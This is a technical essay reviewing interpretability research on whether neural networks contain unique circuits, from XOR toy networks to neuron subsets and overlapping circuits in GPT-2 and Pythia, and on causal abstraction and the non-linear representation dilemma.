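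The example also shows that the minimal circuits depend on the method of ablation. Deleting nodes outright gave five. Suppose we instead give each node outside the circuit its value on some other input, chosen separately for each node. Then v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> no longer reliably cancel, so v<sub>1</sub> alone fails. The four pairs also fail. The only minimal circuit is now v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>5</sub> together.

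Under ordinary deletion, adding a part can break a circuit, as adding v<sub>2</sub> to v<sub>1</sub> does. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the test requires the circuit to match the network throughout a region of inputs, whatever combination of values the parts outside the circuit take from that region. A program can then remove parts one at a time until it reaches a circuit that contains no smaller working circuit, though the result may depend on the order of removal.

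Such tests are much stricter than checking a sample of inputs. On four image-classification tasks, Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in the usual way, with sampled inputs and the deleted parts set to zero. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits they found, depending on the task, provably stayed close to the full network under small changes to the input. Circuits they selected for this property were only slightly larger, at about 16 neurons instead of 13 for handwritten digits, but took around ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. A test like this would probably eliminate some of the 85 XOR circuits, but nothing in the theory implies that it would leave just one.

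*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* extends the original study to more small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. As tasks became simpler, networks tended to have a single causal pathway and more redundant circuits, so a network can contain many circuits but only one underlying pathway, at least on easy tasks.

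### Counting the same algorithm twice

A different objection to the 45,500 readings is that the search allows only two values per neuron. The neuron that could be "neither A nor B" or "not both" has a high activation when neither input is 1, a middling one when one of them is, and a low one when both are. It is most naturally described as counting the ones. Both logic gates are cruder versions of this description, and both fit because a two-valued search can group the middling activation with either the high one or the low one. A search that allowed three values might find fewer readings of this neuron, though it would also allow more complicated algorithms.

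Some of the 159 mappings place the same formula in different parts of the network, and Méloux and colleagues count these as conflicting explanations. This is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network, but it exaggerates the disagreement if the question is only which algorithm the network runs.

Some of the algorithms are also less different than they look. In another XOR network, the team tried 56 formulas and found valid mappings for four. Two of these were

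not (A and B) and (A or B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

The second formula is the first with both intermediate values negated, and its mappings use the same neurons. Swapping activations between runs can't distinguish the two, because the result of a swap doesn't depend on which value we label 0 and which we label 1. The other two formulas are related in the same way. The circuit-first search excluded such relabellings, but this list evidently includes them.

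Sun and Toneva propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. By that standard, the negated formulas should count as one interpretation, since any network that implements the first also implements the second under different labels. It also would not matter where a particular network implements a formula.

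This would reduce the numbers considerably. One set of networks trained without noise averaged 9.9 mappings but only 2.7 algorithms, and merging negated pairs could lower the number of algorithms further. The two formulas in the table would remain separate because they discard different information.

Both formulas can map perfectly onto the same network, but only onto different groups of neurons. If a group carries "A or B", swapping its activations between (0, 0) and (1, 1) can change the output, whereas under the second formula no such swap would. Each mapping correctly describes what happens when we intervene on its own group, so the two conflict only if we insist that one of them is *the* algorithm.

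### Only four inputs

XOR has only four distinct inputs, which provide very little evidence. A neuron's activations on them are four numbers, and it is easy to find a threshold that turns those numbers into some logic gate. A richer set of inputs would probably rule out many of the explanations.

The evidence is mixed on whether these networks have many circuits because XOR has only four inputs. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the training inputs, the average number of perfect circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6. But the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, and the algorithm-first results hardly changed. They also trained a larger network to classify images of digits and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers. Images of digits vary far more than the inputs to XOR, so the small number of inputs can't be the whole explanation. But the last layers of a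 good classifier may have reduced that variety to a few distinct cases.

A series of posts written in collaboration with a group called Groundless examines whether inputs far outside the training range can distinguish between candidate circuits. The network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and learned XOR from noisy inputs. Several sets of neurons reproduced XOR perfectly, and many of these sets did not contain one another, so they were not all a single circuit with extra neurons added.

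The researchers compared the candidates with the full network on noisy inputs, and then on inputs such as (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1. These tests still did not clearly separate the two best candidates, 34 and 44. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the candidates differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Candidate 44 was more robust to noise, while candidate 47 did better far from the training range. Some candidates gave the right answer under noise more often than the full network, which makes them better at XOR but worse as explanations of that network.

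It is also unclear how much agreement at (0, 10) should count for. Training on values near 0 and 1 barely constrains what the network does at 10, and its behaviour there may have little to do with how it computes XOR.

*poking and editing the circuits*, the third post, returns to the first network and changes the activations of single neurons. With values in the normal range, candidate 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better than candidate 44. More extreme values inside the circuit were uninformative, probably because the network's activation function flattens out at both ends. Extreme values outside the circuit changed the full network's output for every candidate, so no candidate contained all the neurons that can affect that output.

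The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, combines a circuit's activations from one run with the rest of the network's activations from another. Several candidate circuits got perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. Candidate 34 alone ranked first on tests of the rest of the network, such as whether it could restore the right answer without the circuit. This is some evidence that better experiments can narrow down the candidates, although it comes from four inputs to one tiny network.

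Candidate 34 is a set of neurons, however, and there are several ways to choose the connections between them. All the best versions got the same scores, including versions that do not contain one another. This is expected, because the test swaps the activations of whole neurons and all the versions have the same neurons. To choose between them, the researchers plan to study the weights instead.

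## Do language models also admit several circuits?

When given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the kingdom in *The Lion King*, the language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", the villain. Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons related to the film. Removing them changed the answer to "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas it was still 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers were removed instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata uses this demonstration to support a working hypothesis that most neurons have a readable meaning.

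The random neurons are a sound control, so the 18 clearly matter to the answer. But perhaps ten of them, or ten other neurons, would have been enough. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, points out that the essay does not report how Goodfire chose the size of the group or what it replaced the activations with. Yavuz studies similar groups in smaller models. Each group has 12 neurons, so it has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 subsets. A computer can test them all, much as Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in their XOR networks.

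### Every subset of twelve neurons

One of the two experiments gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz measured the margin, the right option's score minus the wrong option's, and picked the 12 neurons that seemed to matter most when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing the group. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

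When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The activations hardly vary between questions. They typically differ from their average by 0.12, and their typical size is 2.53. Zeroing such a steady signal does damage, which most researchers would accept as evidence that the neurons help to recall capitals, but nothing suggests that the signal contains any information about Paris. A comparison with random neurons cannot reveal this, because it only shows that the chosen neurons matter more than others.

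The other experiment uses questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, the model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the question of who the main character is, and copied the activations of 12 neurons at the last token into the run on the full question. The answer counts as flipped if the model then gives "Simba" a higher score than "Scar".

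| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the Lion King answer | Questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. The last column shows how many of the answers flipped by the whole group are also flipped by each of two subsets on its own, where the subsets share no neurons. For these questions, the 12 neurons are not a single indispensable unit.

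The neurons' effect is at least specific to their question. Patching them on a different question, with activations from that question's own first step, typically lowered the margin by 9–18%, compared with more than 150% on their own question. But the effect does not depend only on the intermediate answer. Copying in their activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by 85–92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" and requires no information about Simba.

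Yavuz gives other caveats. The search for disjoint subsets relied on scores, without checking what text the model would generate. Yavuz did check the text for four subsets of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B on the Lion King question. Each produced "Simba", but all four shared two neurons. The method for choosing the 12 favours neurons that have an effect individually, and could miss neurons that work only in combination. The models are also much smaller than Qwen3-32B, so the results are not direct evidence about Goodfire's 18 neurons.

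### Why confidence matters

Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the questions with small margins may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

There is a simple reason to expect it, however. In a model where six neurons each lower the margin by 1 when patched, a margin of 2.5 means that any three of them flip the answer, so the six can be split into two groups that each flip it. If the margin is 3.5, it takes four neurons, and any two groups of four share at least two. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the margin differs.

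The real neurons behaved roughly like this. A sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down a little, accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. The three models also fit the pattern, since Qwen3-1.7B had the fewest disjoint subsets and its groups moved the margin least relative to its size. So two disjoint subsets may just be two ways to collect enough small contributions to change the answer, rather than two mechanisms. In that case, we can't say which neurons are necessary until we specify how large a change we want, and a study that counts flipped answers will find more alternative subsets on questions the model nearly gets wrong.

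### Two circuits that share 4% of their connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives on purpose. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 connections between its components if one counts the query, key and value inputs of each attention head separately. Their method gives every connection a switch and trains the switches to keep the right answer while using few connections. It also rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. Once it has found a circuit *R*, the next search has an extra penalty

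L<sub>overlap</sub> = (1/|E|) Σ<sub>e∈R</sub> p<sub>e</sub>

where |E| is the number of connections in the model and p<sub>e</sub> is the probability that the switch for connection *e* is on. The search can still reuse connections from *R*, but at a cost.

For the indirect-object task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. With everything else set to zero, each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and were at least 91% accurate.

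The circuits differ mostly in how they connect their components, and less in which components they use. Of the heads and MLP layers that appear in either circuit, 64% appear in both. But each circuit uses around 70% of all components, so two random selections of that size would already overlap by about 54% by the same measure.

Some of this variety comes from a lenient test. A circuit passes if it gives one name a higher score than the other, whatever scores it gives the rest of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues also used another search method, Edge Pruning, with two training goals. When circuits had to get the names right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. A stricter standard therefore narrows the class of acceptable circuits considerably, but still leaves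 more than one.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads, which take over after an ablation, because the circuits are all active during normal operation. The experiments don't establish this. A circuit that works when the rest of the model is zeroed out may work differently, or not matter at all, when the rest is running. Removing the smaller circuit from the model leaves 93% of the larger one's connections in place, yet the remaining model picks the right name only 46% of the time. If the larger circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have done the task well. The larger circuit may need the 96 connections it shares with the smaller one, or the model's thousands of other connections may interfere with it. Removing only the 1,062 connections unique to the smaller circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

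### Three connections

The shared connections may well be important. Chen and colleagues ran their search 20 times on the indirect-object task and got circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. The circuits used 7,382 connections in total, but only 11 appeared in all of them. The researchers take this as a sign that there is no common core. Yet when they kept only the connections the circuits shared, 11 were enough for more than 90% accuracy, while a typical circuit has over 900.

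They then searched within those 11 for the smallest set that still worked and found a chain of three connections. The first leads from the input to the first MLP layer, the second from there to the values of a late attention head, and the third from that head to the output. These three connections alone produce the right name in 86.7% of cases.

The three-connection circuit may solve the task by counting names. Wang and colleagues had identified its attention head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In this circuit the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every position. A typical prompt mentions John twice and Mary once, so the head would lower John's score more, leaving Mary's higher. The circuit would then work without the heads that direct attention in the full model.

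Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three connections is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowers it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This is puzzling because the connections form a chain. Removing one already stops everything that flows along the chain, so the loss of that path can't explain why the model fails after a second removal.

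The three connections are also harder to avoid together than one at a time. With all three forbidden, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task. It did find good circuits when the researchers split the prompts by whether the repeated name came first or second at the start of the sentence, so a circuit can do without the three connections if it only has to handle one word order. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that the task is a single thing. That seems fair, but the result also means that the core matters for the task as researchers usually define it.

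### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. A network with 20 connections, for example, has 184,756 circuits that keep exactly ten of them. If each connection changes the score on a prompt by at most 1, and the changes add up, every circuit's total lies between −10 and 10. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves only 201 possible totals, so more than 900 circuits must have the same rounded total.

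In general, two circuits of *s* connections must give nearly the same output if

C(E, s) > (2sB/δ + 1)<sup>D</sup>

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* of the *E* connections, *B* is the largest effect a connection can have, and δ is the precision. *D* is the number of prompts times the number of scores per prompt. A further count shows when the two circuits can also have little in common.

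The counting argument weakens as prompts are added, because the number of possible combinations of totals grows exponentially. In the small example, two prompts allow 201² = 40,401 combinations, still fewer than the number of circuits. Three prompts allow about 8 million, so two circuits are no longer guaranteed to match. A language model has far more circuits, but a task usually has hundreds of prompts. The counting also shows only that two circuits match each other. The theorem assumes that they match the full model and that the effects of connections add up. The case for several circuits in GPT-2 therefore rests on the experiments.

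### Rare words and common words

Two circuits that share few connections might still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models, which have public training data and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The team varied only how common the words were in the training data, keeping them all in lower case and matching their length. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed control in each model.

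The models may use different circuits for rare and common words, but the evidence is mixed. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common ones, while circuits from more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rare words were also larger, which may explain the gap. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, where they weren't systematically larger, circuits from common words transferred better in four of the five models.

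Most of the structural difference between circuits has little to do with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits found using different words from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%.

Makou and colleagues then isolated the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits. These connections achieved nothing by themselves. When added to the connections that all conditions shared, they raised the largest model's accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that had seemed specific to rare words helped nearly as much with common words. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

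The team also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts, both within and across bands. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time in both cases. However, late in the network the stream at that position already contains the answer, which weakens this evidence.

The same tests can detect a real difference, which is a better reason to trust the result. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized word after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the circuits extracted from them differed in function as well as structure. However, the tests could miss an advantage of one or two percentage points for a circuit's own band, and they cannot detect differences between token positions or between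 features inside a single component.

Much of the variation was in the connections between the same components. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. All 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction were among these components. The question of which heads copy the word therefore has a fairly stable answer across conditions, but the exact list of connections differs each time.

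### Rivals or one redundant mechanism

Two circuits are rival explanations if they imply different accounts of what the network computes. If they carry out the same steps through different connections, they are samples of one redundant mechanism. How much they overlap doesn't determine which case holds, because circuits can implement the same algorithm through different connections or share components while implementing different algorithms.

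The most informative experiment would change an intermediate step where the accounts differ. In the indirect-object task, one such step is passing on the position of the repeated name. One could alter this position in each of the two circuits that share 4% of their connections. If both circuits change their answers on the same prompts, they are probably following the same procedure. If only one does, they are competing explanations, and making the same change in the full model would show which of them, if either, describes the model.

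The three-connection circuit is easier to test. If it counts names, a second mention of Mary should make it favor the wrong name about half the time, compared with 23% for the full model. A result near 50% would mean that the small circuit gets the usual prompts right for a different reason from the full model.

For copying, the evidence favours redundancy, because the extra connections are interchangeable and the tests could have shown otherwise. The neuron subsets also suggest redundancy, though less strongly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) finds that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. This is what one would expect if many neurons contribute to the same answer. For the indirect-object circuits, nobody has yet compared the steps,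 so both readings remain possible.

Copying may be an unusually favourable case. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* linked single pathways to simple tasks, and copying a word is about as simple as a language task can be. Harder tasks might involve mechanisms that compute different things, like the two routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to reach "Austin". Even these routes aren't competing explanations, though, because the model appears to use both and a full explanation would include both.

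If the circuits are samples of one mechanism, it makes sense to take many. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which worked well for copying. Relying on this alone is risky, though. In the indirect-object task, the three connections come from the part that all the circuits shared, yet they may solve the task by a shortcut that the full model hardly uses.

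## Can any algorithm be found in any network?

To decide whether two circuits carry out the same steps, researchers must first specify which activations correspond to which step. They do this with an alignment map, which translates between a network's activations, which are lists of numbers, and an algorithm's variables, such as "the repeated name came second". So far, researchers have used simple maps, such as a threshold on a neuron or a rotation that picks out a direction. If any map is allowed, almost any network counts as implementing every algorithm that solves its task.

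### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model, such as a network *L*, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm *H*. Let τ be the function that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω the function that translates interventions. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. The left side means intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The right side means translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute if they always lead to the same state.

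*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) contains an example small enough to check by hand, simplified from a larger network in *Causal Abstraction*. The input is two pairs of numbers, and the task is to decide whether both pairs match or neither does, where a pair matches if its two numbers are equal. The answer is "yes" for (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and "no" for (1, 1, 0, 1). The algorithm is a circuit with two intermediate variables. B<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the first pair matches, B<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" if B<sub>1</sub> = B<sub>2</sub>.

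The network has two hidden layers of four neurons:

(a, b, c, d) = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> − x<sub>4</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> − x<sub>3</sub>)

(e, f, g, k) = ReLU(a + b − c − d, c + d − a − b, a + b, c + d)

y = ReLU(e + f − 0.99g − 0.99k)

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no". *a* + *b* is the absolute difference between the inputs in the first pair, and *c* + *d* is the absolute difference for the second pair. If all inputs are 0 or 1, *e* and *f* are enough. The other two neurons matter when inputs can be any real numbers, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts. With differences of 0.5 and 0.3, *e* + *f* is 0.2, which would mean "no", but subtracting 0.99 · 0.8 brings the sum below zero.

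To align the two, let B<sub>1</sub> be 1 if *a* = *b* and 0 otherwise, and let B<sub>2</sub> be 1 if *c* = *d* and 0 otherwise. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. The last row of the table shows a run on (1, 1, 0, 1) in which *a* and *b* take their values from the run on (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Run | a, b, c, d | e, f, g, k | y | Network | B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub> | Circuit |
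|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Swap | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

The swap changes B<sub>1</sub> from 1 to 0, which makes it equal to B<sub>2</sub>, and both the circuit and the network change their answer to "yes".

The match holds only for activations that some input can produce. Since x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub> can't both be positive, *a* and *b* are never both 1. If we set both to 1 while the second pair matches, the circuit outputs "yes" because *a* = *b*, but the network outputs 0.02, which means "no". The definition therefore allows the map to leave such values out.

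### Distributed alignment search

The network above keeps each variable in its own neurons, because somebody built it that way. Trained networks usually don't. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates the difference with a two-neuron network that computes "*p* and *q*". It rotates its inputs by 20 degrees and adds up the results:

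h<sub>1</sub> = 0.94p − 0.34q

h<sub>2</sub> = 0.34p + 0.94q

y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> − 1.8

A positive *y* means "true". If h<sub>1</sub> carries *p*, copying it from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the answer true, but *y* is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. If we instead undo the rotation first, the two coordinates are exactly *p* and *q*. Copying the *p* coordinate and then redoing the rotation gives a *y* of 0.08, which is positive as expected. The hypothesis about the algorithm was right, and the first test failed only because it used the wrong coordinates.

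Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable. They then repeat these steps for many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the layer's activations by a rotation matrix *R*.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to a variable in one run with those from the other.
3. Multiply by R<sup>−1</sup> and run the rest of the network.
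4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust *R* to reduce the difference.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

The first test used networks trained on the two-pairs task, with random vectors in place of the numbers. In the first hidden layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the search reached an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that makes both comparisons. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. For a rival algorithm, which stores the first object and makes all the comparisons later, IIA stayed near 50%, about chance. The method failed to raise IIA in random networks unless their hidden layers were far larger than the input. It therefore seemed able to tell a right algorithm from a wrong one.

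The work above used rotations, but the method also works with any invertible function that is smooth enough to train. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains non-linear maps on language models using the same kind of swap.

### A map that contains the answers

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that non-linear maps can make the test trivial. If the map for each layer can be any bijection, meaning any one-to-one function that reaches every point of the space, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The interventions in the theorem are swaps of the kind just described. It rests on five assumptions:

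- One can list all possible inputs, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
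- The network solves the task.

The two-pairs task with inputs of 0 and 1 shows how the proof works. We can number its 16 inputs by reading them as binary numbers, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8. In a layer with two coordinates, the map can turn the activation for input 13 into the code (13, 13) and the activation for input 8 into (8, 8). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so we can read any variable of any algorithm from the first coordinate while the second preserves everything else.

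Copying the first coordinate from input 8 into the run on input 13 gives (8, 13). No input has this code, so we can choose which activation it stands for. If the first coordinate represents B<sub>1</sub>, the algorithm's answer after the swap is "yes", as in the table, so we choose an unused activation that leads the network to "yes". If it instead represents the first number of the input, which is 1 in both runs, the algorithm's answer remains "no", so we choose an activation that leads to "no". The same network passes the test for both algorithms because the map in each case contains the right answer to every possible swap.

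This still works with infinitely many inputs, because some activations always remain unused. The inputs can be put in a list, so the mixed codes can too. But a slight change to an activation with a clear winner doesn't change the winner, so a whole region of activations leads to the same answer, and even a tiny region contains more points than an infinite list can hold. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

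The assumption that different inputs produce different activations matters because a network that discards information rules out some algorithms. The hand-built network violates this assumption, since (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both produce (0, 0, 0, 1) in the first hidden layer. Setting the first number to 1 should leave the answer at "no" in the first case and change it to "yes" in the second, but the network can't give two answers from the same activations. So no map, however complicated, can find the first number in that layer.

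Networks seldom discard information about their inputs completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations. In their small trained network, they also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations.

### Algorithms in untrained networks

The theorem implies that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues tried, using reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. On the two-pairs task, with rotations, they found the two comparisons in the first layer but much less clearly in the third, as in the original experiments. With the non-linear maps, they found them almost perfectly in all three layers. A researcher's conclusion about whether the comparisons are still there in the third layer could therefore depend on the kind of map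 used. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

They then turned to indirect objects and four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. (They did less well on the fully trained versions of the two smallest.)

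The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task. A likely explanation is that the scored runs contain a swap. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and leave the model's own wrong answer, but after a swap the map can select an activation that leads to the right answer, as it did for the code (8, 13).

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A rotation, which is a linear map, came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

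On the two-pairs task, IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every map, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The maps probably had too little capacity. IIA on the training examples did not rise above 55% when there were 1.28 million of them, but it exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000, presumably because the map could memorize a set that small.

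This algorithm was also hard to find in the trained network because the network had moved inputs with the same results on both comparisons very close together. In the first layer, the closest pair of such inputs was about 20 times closer than the closest pair that differed in a comparison. In the raw input, it was only about twice as close. The network had almost discarded the details of the objects, and a map of limited power could not recover them. The low score therefore reflects a property of the network, but only when the map's power is limited.

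### Rocks and automata

Philosophers had already encountered this problem with physical systems. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if a system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then practically everything implements every computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through three slightly different states. If we label the first and last states A and the middle one B, then by this definition the rock runs a program whose states are A, B and A.

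David Chalmers answered that a physical system does not implement a computation just because its sequence of states can be labeled to match. On his account, each component of the computation's state must correspond to a part of the system, and the parts must affect each other as the components do. The rock does not meet this requirement because nothing in it corresponds to what the program would have done from a different state. Geiger and colleagues regard causal abstraction as a precise version of this kind of requirement.

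The theorem shows that the requirement is too weak if "part" can mean any coordinate that an invertible function produces. The map from the proof gives the right result for every swap, so it meets the causal conditions that the rock does not. But the theorem is narrower than Putnam's and Searle's claims, because it covers only algorithms that compute the same function as the network.

Requiring parts to be groups of neurons would block the proof, but it would also mean that the two-neuron network doesn't represent *p* and *q*, merely because it stores them rotated by 20 degrees. Anyone who wants to allow the rotation but forbid the lookup table needs a reason to treat them differently.

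Geiger and colleagues give an example near this line, a circuit with two intermediate variables. D<sub>1</sub> records whether the first pair matches, and D<sub>2</sub> is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step. The circuit has no variable for the second pair. But D<sub>1</sub> = D<sub>2</sub> exactly when the second pair matches, so we can recode (D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>) as (B<sub>1</sub>, B<sub>2</sub>) without losing information. The circuit then counts as an implementation of the original algorithm.

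The recoding makes interventions awkward. To set B<sub>1</sub> to 1, we have to fix D<sub>1</sub> at 1 and also replace the function that computes D<sub>2</sub> with one that compares only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to call this an implementation, because it allows complete control of the circuit in terms of the algorithm, but they doubt it would explain well how the circuit solves the task.

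### Allowing only linear maps

Requiring the maps to be linear blocks the proof, because a rotation can't send each mixed code to an activation of our choice. The restriction is also reasonable because later neurons can read a linearly stored variable in a single step. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although they mentioned small recurrent networks that store symbols that way.

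The best evidence for linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm Sutter and colleagues chose in advance. The task was to compute

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

which is equivalent to

Q and (P or R)

where *P*, *Q* and *R* each state that two vectors are equal. They trained one network to keep "P and Q" and "Q and R" in fixed neurons of its second layer, and another to keep "Q" and "P or R" there. In that layer, linear maps gave a perfect score to the algorithm each network had learned, and only about 75% and 65% to the other one. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. This is a clear success for linear maps, but an easy one, because the training had put the variables exactly where a linear map can find them.

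Linear maps also don't guarantee a single answer, and the original work on distributed alignment search includes a case where two descriptions fit. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a rotation found a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100%. But a further rotation split this variable almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the two-pairs network, the same check failed to split the comparison into its objects, with an IIA of about 51%.

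Whether a map is linear also depends on the coordinates used to describe the network's activations. We could recode a layer's activations with a non-linear invertible function and have the next layer undo it. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, an abstraction of the original network carries over to the recoded one. The algorithm is the same, but a map that was linear before the recoding generally won't be linear afterwards. Allowing only linear maps therefore assumes that the network's given coordinates are the right ones to start from. That may well be true, but a method that looks only for linearly stored variables can't test it.

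### Charging for complexity

Researchers could instead allow all maps and penalize complicated ones. The Pythia experiments suggest that this would work in clear cases. Before training, only the larger non-linear maps could align the 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. By the end of training, maps with one or two layers aligned it perfectly, and rotations did so almost perfectly. We should expect this pattern if a model gradually learns something like the algorithm.

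Researchers have had the same debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Different researchers have proposed checking how much a probe can memorize, reporting its accuracy and complexity together, or measuring how short a description of the probe and its errors can be. Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate was never resolved.

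The theory of causal abstraction offers no guidance on how to weigh a map's accuracy against its simplicity. Suppose a rotation matches one algorithm on 90% of swaps, and a two-layer map matches another on 98%. Someone still has to decide whether the additional eight percentage points justify the extra layer.

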